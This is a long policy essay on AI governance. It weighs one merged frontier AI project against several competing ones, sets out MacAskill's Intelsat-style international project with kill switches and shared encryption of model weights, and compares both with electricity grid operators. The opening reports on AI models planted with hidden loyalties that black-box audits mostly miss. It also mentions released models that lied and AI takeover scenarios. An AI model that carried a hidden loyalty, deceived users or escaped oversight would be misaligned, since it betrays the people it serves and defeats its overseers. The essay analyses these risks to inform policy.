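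AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve everyone while covertly advancing the interests of one person or group. If AI does most of the work of building new AI, the head of a project could have each generation make the next one loyal, and very few other people, perhaps none, would need to know. Loyal systems could eventually be running government offices or weapons.

A few people could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political takeover. They might not have to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

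A single project makes exclusive access much easier, since nobody else in the West would have a comparable model. It has less effect on whether AI is obedient, because a government could also demand obedience from five suppliers, although it would have to persuade or coerce all of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* rates the danger as significantly higher with one project, but still serious with several.

Secret loyalties could be very hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that standard tests never detected a planted loyalty when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and detected it at most 17% of the time when they did. They found that checking the training data worked better.

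If that holds for frontier models, an auditor who can inspect the training data is more useful than many firms testing the finished product. Rival developers seldom see each other's training data, so competition may do less to expose secret loyalties than Hadshar and Davidson hope. But competition would make it more likely that some powerful models were free of any given loyalty.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends protections including independent audits, wider access to powerful models, and a rule that armies buy AI from several suppliers. It advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power.

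### Whether many sellers could restrain one developer

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project might do only pre-training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies, which would fine-tune them and compete to sell access. A stricter version in the forum discussion would have more than five such companies and bar the project from all other business. The project could not sell directly to the public or spend its profits on political lobbying.

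Belfield suggests a similar arrangement for the allied partnership, in which licensed organisations in each country could hold the weights, fine-tune them and sell access. He compares these organisations to nuclear power stations supplied by a central uranium plant. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or gave it dangerous abilities.

Such an arrangement would have benefits. Companies would compete on price and adapt the model to local languages and laws. If one seller turned a customer away, the customer could try another, so the project would no longer decide alone who got access.

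But the model layer would still be a monopoly, however many sellers there were, and every seller's product would have the model's faults. The project would choose what to train and when to release it. It would also set the terms for sellers to get the model, unless someone else had that power.

Hadshar and Davidson raise a further objection to their own suggestion. A competing developer sells good models because it would otherwise lose business, but a single project would share them only because of a policy, which is easier to reverse than competitive pressure. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it became extremely powerful.

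The objection is strongest if the officials who direct the project also grant the licences, because they could then end access at will. It is weaker if another body must also agree and has some means of enforcement. The allies Belfield describes would have such a means, since the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are essential to making advanced chips. However, he doubts that Asian allies who rely on American military protection could credibly threaten to leave. Their bargaining position would also weaken once the project had its chips and a large lead.

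Sellers with their own copy of the weights would be safer than sellers who only have API access, but the project could still refuse them the next model, and last year's weights may be a poor substitute when models improve quickly.

Hadshar and Davidson propose limiting a leading company's advantage by making it sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power accounts for better algorithms as well as the amount of computation. The same rule could keep the sellers from falling too far behind a single project, though someone would have to enforce it.

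The project's need for revenue could protect sellers' access for a while. If their fees paid for the next training run, excluding them would hurt the project. It would have less to lose if it had government funding, or if its AI had become more valuable for the project's own research and strategy than for sale. The protection would therefore weaken as the models became more powerful.

Having several developers doesn't guarantee competition. One reader imagined five developers who would each have to spend $10 million to start selling access. A lone seller would earn $100 million, but price competition between several would leave them with no profit, so all five might hold back. One author thought that at least one developer would start selling anyway, and the reader agreed that real markets rarely behave like the example.

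Governments and companies can also restrict access to AI models in a market with several developers. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns, and cut off allied countries almost by accident. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski objects to a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it.

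Competition did not prevent either restriction, but the customers could still turn to other developers. A government that wanted to end all access would have to act against several companies, each with its own weights, money and lawyers, whereas a single project could end it by changing its terms. Hadshar and Davidson's objection therefore rests on a difference of degree, though a large one.

### Slowing the race without merging the companies

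The need for a merger depends partly on whether regulation can control racing. Hadshar and Davidson think it probably can. They also think competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine their rivals' products and want to look more responsible. They admit that good regulation is hard, especially in a new field.

One critic in the forum discussion expected regulation to go badly and argued that any regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, since a central body would decide who could train which models. A co-author replied that this is very different from giving one project sole control of the technology. A regulator that can block a training run doesn't get a powerful model to use for its own purposes.

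The critic also saw little sign of companies competing to be safer. In a later exchange, the critic noted that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the critic, had switched to these models because they were more capable. The author agreed that this was discouraging and had become more worried about racing, but did not expect a typical government-led project to do much better. By then, the author thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

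In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their statement weakens the claim that competitors can't ask for restraint together, but it doesn't show that the companies would accept a slowdown if it meant losing their lead.

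Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with a plan that keeps the companies separate. The government would specify the point at which AI that automates AI research becomes a severe risk. Past that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. Fist and Khan want to avoid rules that concentrate power in a few companies, and they are not sure the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides.

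Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that training will become too expensive for several developers and force a merger anyway. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each take half the revenue and still cover their costs. A government can also gain influence without a merger. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies, control over computing power and national-security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun.

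### China's response and the risk of theft

A larger American lead would leave more time for safety only if China didn't speed up as well. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up and to try harder to steal the weights. They also worry that if the US government justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find it hard to pause at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

Belfield is more hopeful about an allied project. No president could easily use it for a surprise attack, because many governments and companies would have to know. The partners would also need to tell each other about training runs and safety tests, and they could pass some of that information to China to reassure it. But he too recognises that a rival that expected to lose the race might threaten cyberattacks, a blockade or even military strikes.

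A reader in the forum discussion suggested comparing projects at the same level of capability instead of on the same date. China would have the same reason to steal a given model whether one company or a national project had built it, and the national project would presumably guard it better. One author disagreed, because China would infer from the decision to merge that the US regarded AGI as decisive. Perhaps an open merger for the sake of safety would be a milder signal. These are all guesses about motives, and Hadshar and Davidson list China's reaction among the things they could be wrong about.

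Another reader used invented numbers to argue that one target is safer than three. Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, they must divide their effort, so the chance for each might fall to 33%. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

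This treats the thefts as independent and assumes that all three models are equally worth stealing. It also assumes that three projects would get weaker protection, but one of the authors expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects against state-backed attackers.

A merged project could be easier to infiltrate if it grew large enough. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people whom a spy might recruit, while a rushed national project might hire 1,000. On balance, Hadshar and Davidson think merging would make the weights harder to steal. They expect it to protect the weights more against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

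### AI takeover or human abuse of power

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about merging, because they fear different things. Some worry most about AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, while others worry more about the people who control the AI.

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A merger therefore couldn't reduce it by more than 10 percentage points, and they think the reduction would be small. Someone who puts the risk at 50% has much more to gain from a merger and might accept a higher chance of dictatorship in return.

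One reader said that the case against merging depends almost entirely on that low estimate, since humans can abuse AI only while they control it. The reader didn't want the US defence department or any company to control humanity's future, but preferred almost any human group to a permanent, accidental loss of control. One author replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. A merger could also increase the risk of takeover if it sped up the race with China.

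Another reader opposed a merger under President Trump because they expected him to appoint someone indifferent to the dangers. But the same administration would also be responsible for regulating separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a well-run single project and well-regulated competitors both depend on a competent government, so a country that can't manage one may not be able to manage the other.

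They are more certain that the question is open than they are of their own answer, and they tell readers not to be very confident that centralising would be good. They think the gap between good and bad versions of a single project is much larger than the average difference between one project and several. They could change their minds if there were a reliable way for a single project to keep selling advanced AI and guard against a coup, but they had not seen a convincing design for such a project.

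## Intelsat and the plan to build AGI the same way

The philosopher William MacAskill published a detailed design for such a project with Forethought in January 2026. He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Under Intelsat's early rules, the US could decide routine matters alone but needed some allied votes for important ones. MacAskill thinks similar terms might persuade the US to share control of AGI.

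### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s, the US could have built a satellite network alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains why it invited partners. The government wanted a quick success in the space race, more influence in developing countries, and a way to stop the telephone company AT&T from creating a private monopoly. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have carried calls between the US and Europe. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations.

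In 1962, Congress created a private company, Comsat, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement.

Intelsat began as a partnership. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), its members, rather than Intelsat itself, owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had paid. Estimates of each country's international telephone traffic determined the shares, and a member's share was also its number of votes on the governing committee. Comsat held the American share and managed the whole system.

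The US started with 61% of the votes. (MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%, which looks like a mistake.) Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (61 × 0.83), which was still enough to win an ordinary vote.

For 14 kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellites, budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. Even with Canada, Australia and Japan, which had 8.5 points between them, the US needed at least one European country. If the committee failed to settle certain matters within 60 days, the required margin fell to the 8.5 points those three countries held. Europe could therefore delay a satellite or a launch but not block it permanently.

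In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously, and much of Comsat's power came from running the system. Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose the contractors, though contracts above $500,000 needed the committee's approval. According to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Comsat also signed the standard agreements for satellite capacity on the group's behalf.

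The US also had a source of control outside the treaty, because it made the rockets. From 1965, a presidential order barred American launches of communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979.

### How the US gave up its majority

The interim agreement required the members to negotiate a permanent one, and talks began in 1969. The first head of the American delegation expected to finish in a single conference, but the talks took 27 months, as a later head recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

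By then, Intelsat had 69 members, and many of them wanted an international organisation instead of one run by an American company. The US wanted to give the assembly of all members a minor role and to keep Comsat as manager "at least for the present", according to the briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the conference agreed the final text in May 1971.

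The new treaty took effect in February 1973 and was published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). It made Intelsat the owner of the satellites and tied each member's investment share to its actual use of them. Comsat kept a management contract for six years, after which a director general would be fully in charge. The board of governors appointed the director general, subject to the assembly's approval, and could dismiss that person for cause.

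No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes, however much of the system their country used. Four or more governors with two-thirds of the votes could pass an important decision. With 40%, the US could prevent a two-thirds majority, since the other governors had only 60%. But all the governors except three could also pass a decision, whatever their share of the votes, so the US could not block a decision alone.

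The other members could not have forced these terms on the US, because the treaty could take effect only after members with two-thirds of the shares had accepted it. Until then, the interim agreement would have continued. Washburn thought Comsat's managers accepted the change because membership was growing and they saw that the organisation had to evolve. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the US had always expected to make concessions later in exchange for early control. It had cared most about the first decisions, especially the type of satellite, and had got its way on those by 1971.

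The US had also wanted Intelsat to remain the only system, while European countries wanted the option of a regional one. The treaty let the assembly assess whether a separate international system would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations.

They could still matter to a country that needed an American rocket. The US delegation thought a proposal without two-thirds support in the assembly had failed. According to a letter published by the US State Department, this interpretation affected what the US had told European governments it would do if the assembly objected to their system.

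The weak rule later helped the US. In 1985, the FCC, the American communications regulator, had just approved private competitors to Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the US could go ahead with them even if Intelsat, which then had 110 members, found that they would cause serious harm.

Competition from these companies and from undersea fibre-optic cables eventually led to Intelsat's privatisation, which the US government's audit office (GAO) describes in *Telecommunications* (2004). Competitors complained about Intelsat's legal immunity and tax advantages, while its own leaders thought decisions among governments took too long. Many of the state telephone companies that held shares in Intelsat were also moving towards private ownership. A U.S. Senate report noted that most of Intelsat belonged to members that were already private, partly private or committed to privatisation.

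Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a company. Congress then told the FCC to consider, when deciding on Intelsat's licences to serve the American market, whether Intelsat had met certain conditions for privatisation. In July 2001, Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda, and its members received shares in that company. The US had given up its majority in the 1970s, but it could still influence what Intelsat became because Intelsat needed American customers.

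A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remains. Its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) covers a treaty amendment that ITSO's members approved in 2007 to protect their shared orbital positions and radio frequencies.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill's project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because of their importance to the chip industry. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC is at least as important, but Taiwan could join only as an ordinary member, because MacAskill thinks making it a founder would discourage China from joining.

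Other countries could join by buying shares and accepting the rules, and companies could buy shares too. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ computing operations, and the project could change this limit as algorithms improved. To train a larger model, a member would need the project's permission and would have to accept checks that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

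Countries that didn't join could remain "in good standing" by respecting the limit and not attacking members. They would get cheap API access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

The project would own its models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill is willing to bring AGI sooner this way because he thinks a big lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous points.

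The US would invest 52% of the money and receive 52% of the shares. The other eight founders would have 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries, companies or individuals.

Votes would be proportional to shares. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what the model specification must contain, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

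Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends giving the US so much control. It argues that allies can get most of the benefits of an international project by influencing a few decisions, and that letting the US run daily operations makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

### Counting the votes

If every share carries a vote, the US would have 52% of the votes and would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders together have 15%, which would bring the total to 67%. If even one of them refused, the US would probably have to find votes among the other shareholders. The US would have a veto, since everyone else together has only 48%.

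However, companies and individuals would have no votes. If they bought all of the 23% for sale, only 77 votes would remain, and the US alone would have the 51.3 needed for a two-thirds majority. It would also have that majority at the start, before anyone had bought any of those shares.

It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10%, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The table shows how many more votes the US would need in each case.

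| Shares with votes | Total votes | Two-thirds | Extra votes the US needs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All shares | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 |
| All except half of the 23% | 88.5 | 59.0 | 7.0 |
| All except the whole 23% | 77 | 51.3 | 0 |
| All except half of the 23% and the 10% | 78.5 | 52.3 | 0.3 |
| The founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | 0 |

In several of these cases, the founders' separate approval would be the only real limit on the US. Approval would take two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the US would need five of the other eight, and any four founders could block a major decision.

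But MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments to the treaty. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on offer, the US could rewrite the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission is presumably a mistake, but it would matter a great deal if governments adopted the text.

Intelsat's interim rule avoided this weakness by requiring 12.5 points more than the largest member's own vote. The largest member could therefore never meet the requirement alone, no matter how many shares lost their votes. MacAskill's project could adopt the same rule.

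Someone would also have to determine which decisions were major. Decisions about hiring, security and spending would apparently need only a simple majority, yet they could affect who tests a model for hidden loyalties and how thoroughly. Intelsat's 1971 treaty let the board's chairman classify disputed questions as procedural or substantive, unless two-thirds of the governors present overruled the chairman. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent rule, so the US might be able to settle such disputes with its simple majority.

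### Would the US accept it?

MacAskill gives the US several reasons to join. Its partners would share the cost, and he thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The project would get the newest chips first, and talented researchers might prefer it to a purely American one.

The partners could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus to avoid an American monopoly in airliners. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close and could leave them powerless. He also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the US would give up so little.

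Intelsat's history only partly supports this. The US decided to share its satellite network before its allies had put much pressure on it. European governments considered threatening to build their own but realised they lacked the technology. The US also needed ground stations abroad to make the network global, but it could use AGI at home without any foreign equivalent.

But the US depends on its allies for AI chips far more than it did for satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a shared project more attractive to the US, though it could slow the negotiations. As with Belfield's plan, the partners could lose their bargaining power once the US had enough chips, so the project would have to give them lasting control before then.

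MacAskill's treaty, like Intelsat's first one, would be temporary. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. In 1964, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Europe could hope for a better deal later. But a lead in AGI might grow. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the US might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Other countries would also have little reason to trust its promise to renegotiate.

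### Kill switches and control of the buildings

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. The voting rules could not stop the US government from sending in troops or ordering the staff to ignore the project's board.

MacAskill proposes putting kill switches in the data centres and giving the leaders of every founding country access to them. If the US tried to take over after the project had built AGI, the other countries could shut the machines down.

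The partners would have to notice in time, and the US would have to leave the switches connected. The partners would also have to be willing to cut off a service that their own companies and hospitals might depend on. The threat is probably most convincing early on, while they can still manage without the model. A drill that the US had agreed to would not show whether the switches would work if the US resisted.

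If any one founder could use the switches alone, a false alarm or a stolen password in one country could halt the whole project. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce that risk but make the switches slower to use in an emergency. MacAskill does not specify which arrangement he has in mind.

He also suspects that the US would refuse the arrangement. A milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, would give each founder a fraction of the chips and the power to destroy only that fraction. The US might find that easier to accept, but it would still have its own chips even if every partner destroyed theirs.

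Intelsat's members never had comparable power over the US. American rockets and the American market were outside the organisation, so the members' votes gave them no control over either.

### Dividing the weights

MacAskill's other protection is to encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody can use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agree. He suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that can divide the key that unlocks the weights.

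Suppose the key is a number, s, and any six of the nine founders should be able to recover it. The project chooses five random numbers, a₁ to a₅, and forms the equation

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

The first founder receives f(1), the second receives f(2), and so on. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Any six values determine the equation, and therefore s, but five are consistent with every possible s, so five founders who pooled their parts would learn nothing about the key.

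This would protect a model in storage very well. But the chips that run the model need the weights in usable form. Once six founders had unlocked a model, its operators might be able to copy it, and the founders couldn't take back the key. The company that trained the model would also have had the complete weights before anyone divided them.

If the model were in constant use, the founders would have to leave it unlocked or keep renewing their permission. Engineers could design chips that decrypt the weights only inside sealed hardware and stop working when the permission expires. The US would then have to break into the hardware as well as seize the building. That could give the partners time to react, but a government that had the chips would have a good chance of breaking in eventually. MacAskill recommends dividing the weights only if it is technically feasible.

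### A satellite and a model that anyone can copy

A country that left Intelsat could not take the satellites with it, and someone who stole the designs would still have needed a factory and a rocket. Intelsat could therefore share its technical information widely, and the 1964 agreement let members use inventions from its contracts royalty-free in the joint system.

A founder with a copy of an AGI's weights and enough computers could use the AGI for anything without the other founders' permission, even though the others would still legally own their shares. Supporters reply that the project could share less information than Intelsat did and limit full access to a few trusted countries. They also argue that countries with a stake in the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves.

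Military uses make trust harder. Intelsat's 1971 treaty excluded specialised military services, and armed forces built their own satellite systems. A similar division would be difficult to maintain for AGI, because a model that designs products for a company might also be able to plan cyberattacks. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this problem and suggest limiting membership and perhaps using AI to check that nobody puts the project's models to military use. They also expect AGI's enormous benefits to make an agreement easier, since even a small share could be worth more to a country than holding out for a larger one.

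The ban on outside training would have to be stronger than anything Intelsat achieved. The Soviet Union set up a rival satellite network in 1971, and Intelsat's own members later built regional systems. Intelsat mainly lost business to these competitors. If AGI is as dangerous as MacAskill fears, one unauthorised project could defeat the purpose of the monopoly. He would enforce the ban by denying chips and trade to countries that broke it, which would require the founders to keep cooperating for as long as the ban lasted.

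MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he worries that it could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions and concentrate power. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI systems doing AI research will speed up progress less dramatically, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

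## Electricity grids run by bodies that do not own them

Comsat held the largest share of Intelsat and also ran its satellites. American electricity regulators have spent thirty years trying to separate owning the power grid from running it, because many companies that own high-voltage lines also own power stations and can run the lines to their own advantage.

For most of the twentieth century, a typical American utility owned the power stations, the transmission lines and the local wires in its territory, and had a monopoly there. Independent power stations began to spread after Congress passed a law in 1978 that made utilities buy their output. But a station owner who wanted to sell to a more distant customer had to send the electricity over the local utility's lines, and the utility could refuse to carry it. Building a second set of lines would usually have cost far too much.

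### Equal terms on the utility's own lines

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, first tried to change how utilities behaved without changing who ran the lines. Order 888, of 24 April 1996, required utilities to carry other companies' electricity on terms comparable to those they gave themselves, according to FERC's history of the rule. Each utility had to publish its terms, follow them when it used its own lines, and quote separate prices for generating power and for carrying it. A companion rule, Order 889, made utilities post their spare transmission capacity on a shared information system and barred their sales staff from getting that information early.

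Some critics wanted FERC to make utilities sell their power stations or hand the lines to someone else. The Federal Trade Commission warned that a lighter approach would leave some utilities with the motive and opportunity to abuse their position. FERC chose the lighter approach anyway because it was cheaper and less intrusive, but promised to reconsider if it proved inadequate.

FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), the text of Order 2000, explains why the agency did reconsider. In July 1999, Clarksdale, Mississippi, tried to buy 20 megawatts (MW) from a cooperative called Cajun. The utility Entergy refused to carry the power, saying the connection had no spare capacity. Clarksdale complained, and the next day Entergy posted 1,700 MW of spare capacity, but Cajun had already sold the power to someone else. In another case, a group of Indiana towns learned that the utility AEP,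 which was also responsible for the region's grid security, had cut their incoming supply seven minutes earlier. They had no time to find a replacement, so they bought emergency power from AEP at $100 per megawatt-hour when the market price was $35.

Most of these were accusations from customers and competitors, and a number of utilities denied that discrimination was still a problem. FERC took the accusations seriously because it suspected that customers reported only some incidents. Customers feared retaliation from the company they depended on, complaints were slow and expensive, and a ruling would come too late to recover a sale that could be lost in an afternoon. It was also hard to tell afterwards whether a utility had refused a request to help its own power stations or for a sound technical reason.

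FERC also had an engineering reason for wanting new operators. A region's connected lines behave like a single machine, but more than 100 owners were each running a part of it with incomplete information about the rest.

### Moving the decisions and leaving the lines

FERC's Order 2000 asked utilities to let regional operators run their transmission lines, and no company in the electricity market could control those operators. Joining was voluntary, but a utility that stayed out had to explain why. Peskoe (2023) writes that FERC had concluded that anti-competitive behaviour was systemic, and that its structural reforms placed an independent body between the utilities and decisions about transmission.

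The current US rule, *Regional Transmission Organizations* (eCFR), gives the operator sole authority to approve or refuse requests to use the lines. The operator also calculates how much power the lines can carry, decides whether owners may take a line out of service for planned work, and can order any connected power station to change its output when reliability requires it. Its employees can't have a financial interest in any company in the market. The owners may keep the lines and the right to recover their costs and earn a regulated return.

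Suppose a town needs 100 MW. The utility that owns the only line into the town also owns a local station that produces power at $50 per MWh. An independent station at the far end of the line produces it at $20. Each station can generate 100 MW, but the line can safely carry only 60 MW.

The cheapest way to supply the town is to fill the line with 60 MW from the independent station and get the other 40 MW from the utility's local station, which costs 60 × $20 + 40 × $50 = $3,200 an hour. Suppose the utility runs the line and announces that only 10 MW is available, because it wants to hold the rest in reserve. The town then gets 90 MW from the utility's station, and the cost rises to 10 × $20 + 90 × $50 = $4,700 an hour. The utility has more than doubled its station's sales without building anything or cutting its price.

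With an independent operator, the utility still owns the line and collects a regulated payment for it. But the operator works out that the line can carry 60 MW, invites both stations to offer power, and accepts the cheaper offer until the line is full.

An upgrade that let the line carry all 100 MW would cut the cost to $2,000 an hour. The utility might never propose it, because its own station would then sell nothing. The rule therefore makes the operator responsible for planning new lines as well.

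### Three European options and a British one

The European Union's 2009 electricity directive gave member states three ways to deal with the same conflict. The strictest bars a company that controls power stations from also controlling the transmission network, so an integrated company has to sell one of them. Under the second, which is closest to the American arrangement, the company still owns the network, but a separate operator runs it and plans investment.

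The third option lets the company keep both the network and the job of running it, in a ring-fenced subsidiary with its own staff and a compliance officer. Most of the subsidiary's senior managers must not have worked for the rest of the group in the three years before their appointment, and they can't return to it for four years after they leave.

The European Commission had wanted full separation, but France and Germany, which had large integrated companies, led the opposition. The subsidiary was a compromise that avoided a forced sale. But the parent company still gains if the subsidiary favours the parent's power stations, so regulators have to police the subsidiary's behaviour, much as FERC did under Order 888.

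Britain had a different conflict of interest. National Grid, a private company that owns the transmission lines in England and Wales, also operated the whole British system until 2024. It had no fleet of British power stations to favour, but it earned a regulated return on new lines, and its operating business advised on whether the country needed them. Paying a factory to use less power at busy times can sometimes replace a new line, but it would not have earned National Grid that return. In October 2024, the government bought the operating business for £630 million and turned it into a public corporation, the National Energy System Operator. National Grid and two Scottish companies still owned the transmission lines.

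A grid's owner may want too few power lines or too many, depending on what else it sells. Public ownership removed the British operator's commercial interest but left a government minister as its only shareholder.

### The effect on costs

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured what happened when American grid areas handed control of their lines to independent operators that used auctions to choose which power stations ran. The hourly data cover 98 areas from 1999 to 2012. Sixty of them switched, in 15 waves, so Cicala could compare the change in each with the change over the same period in areas that had not switched.

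Trade in electricity between areas rose by 25% and the savings from that trade by 55%. The extra cost of using expensive stations instead of cheaper ones fell by 16%. Together, these changes cut the cost of generating electricity by about 5%. Cicala puts this saving at about $2.9 billion a year at 1999 levels and $4.9 billion at 2012 levels. A simpler comparison would have shown a saving of 8%, because it would have left out the cost of producing some of the power that areas imported.

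The estimates cover the first two years after each switch, so they don't capture any effect on what companies later built. They also cover only the cost of generation, which is part of a customer's bill. And each area gave up control of its lines and began using auctions at the same time, so the results don't show how much of the 5% came from ending favouritism and how much from auctions or better coordination.

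### PJM and its members' votes

The largest American grid operator, PJM, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It has its own board, but PJM's members, including the owners of power lines and power stations, elect the board and vote on many of PJM's rules.

FERC recognised early that owners might regain control through such votes. In the 1990s, it rejected the first designs for the New England and New York operators because integrated utilities would have had too much weight on the committees that advised the operators' boards.

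PJM's members are divided into five sectors with equal shares of the vote, and a major change needs two-thirds, as Willis explains in *Josh Shapiro Wants Politicians' Hands on the Grid*. (Willis writes for a gas-drilling news site and has little sympathy for the politicians in this dispute.) The sectors for owners of power stations and owners of lines can therefore block a change if both vote solidly against it, because the other three sectors have only 60% of the vote.

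This became a serious problem when data centres began to need far more electricity. In the second half of 2025, an accelerated process produced 12 proposals for connecting them, but the members could not agree on one. The board went ahead with its own plan, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Outlines Plans to Integrate Large Loads in 2026*. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports that by November 2026, the region had a shortfall of roughly 6.8 gigawatts and sharply higher bills. PJM blames the slow arrival of new power stations and lines, so quicker voting would probably have solved only part of the problem.

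At a conference in July, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said that PJM faced a "grave legitimacy crisis". Howland's *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September* (2026) reports her ultimatum. The conference also covered the right to submit proposed changes to FERC, a right PJM shares with its members and the owners of the transmission lines, according to Mondaq's *FERC Holds Conference to Consider Major PJM Governance Reforms* (2026).

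PJM (2026) responded in August with eight reforms that it said would let it act faster and strengthen its independence. The reforms would have made members' votes advisory, lengthened board terms from three years to nine, and added state appointees to the committee that nominates the board.

On 30 September, the members voted on PJM's plan, one from consumer advocates and one from a group of member companies. *A "Grave Legitimacy Crisis" at PJM* (Altenburg, 2026) recounts that only the companies' plan passed, and that PJM told FERC that state representatives did not find it satisfactory. According to Willis, neither of the other plans won even a simple majority. The members approved the final text on 18 November, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, called it "self-serving".

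PJM's managers had in effect asked the members to give up some of their power over PJM, and the members had refused. An operator can be independent of each company in its market and still depend on all of them together. FERC can overrule PJM's members, but a regulator with that power has to be willing to use it.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

AI developers also supply companies that compete with them. Windsurf's coding tool let programmers choose among several developers' models, including Claude, and competed with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. In June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf had less than a week's notice and said it had been willing to pay for the capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's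 $3B takeover news* (2025).

Programmers with their own Anthropic accounts could still use Claude inside Windsurf. Windsurf had some capacity from other suppliers for everyone else, but not enough, so it temporarily offered Google's Gemini at a lower price.

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the takeover reports were the main reason, because it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Kaplan added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on lasting partnerships.

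Competing with Claude Code does not seem to have been enough for a company to lose access to Claude. The American Bazaar noted that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, which are also coding tools, appeared to have direct access to Claude 4 when it launched, while Windsurf did not.

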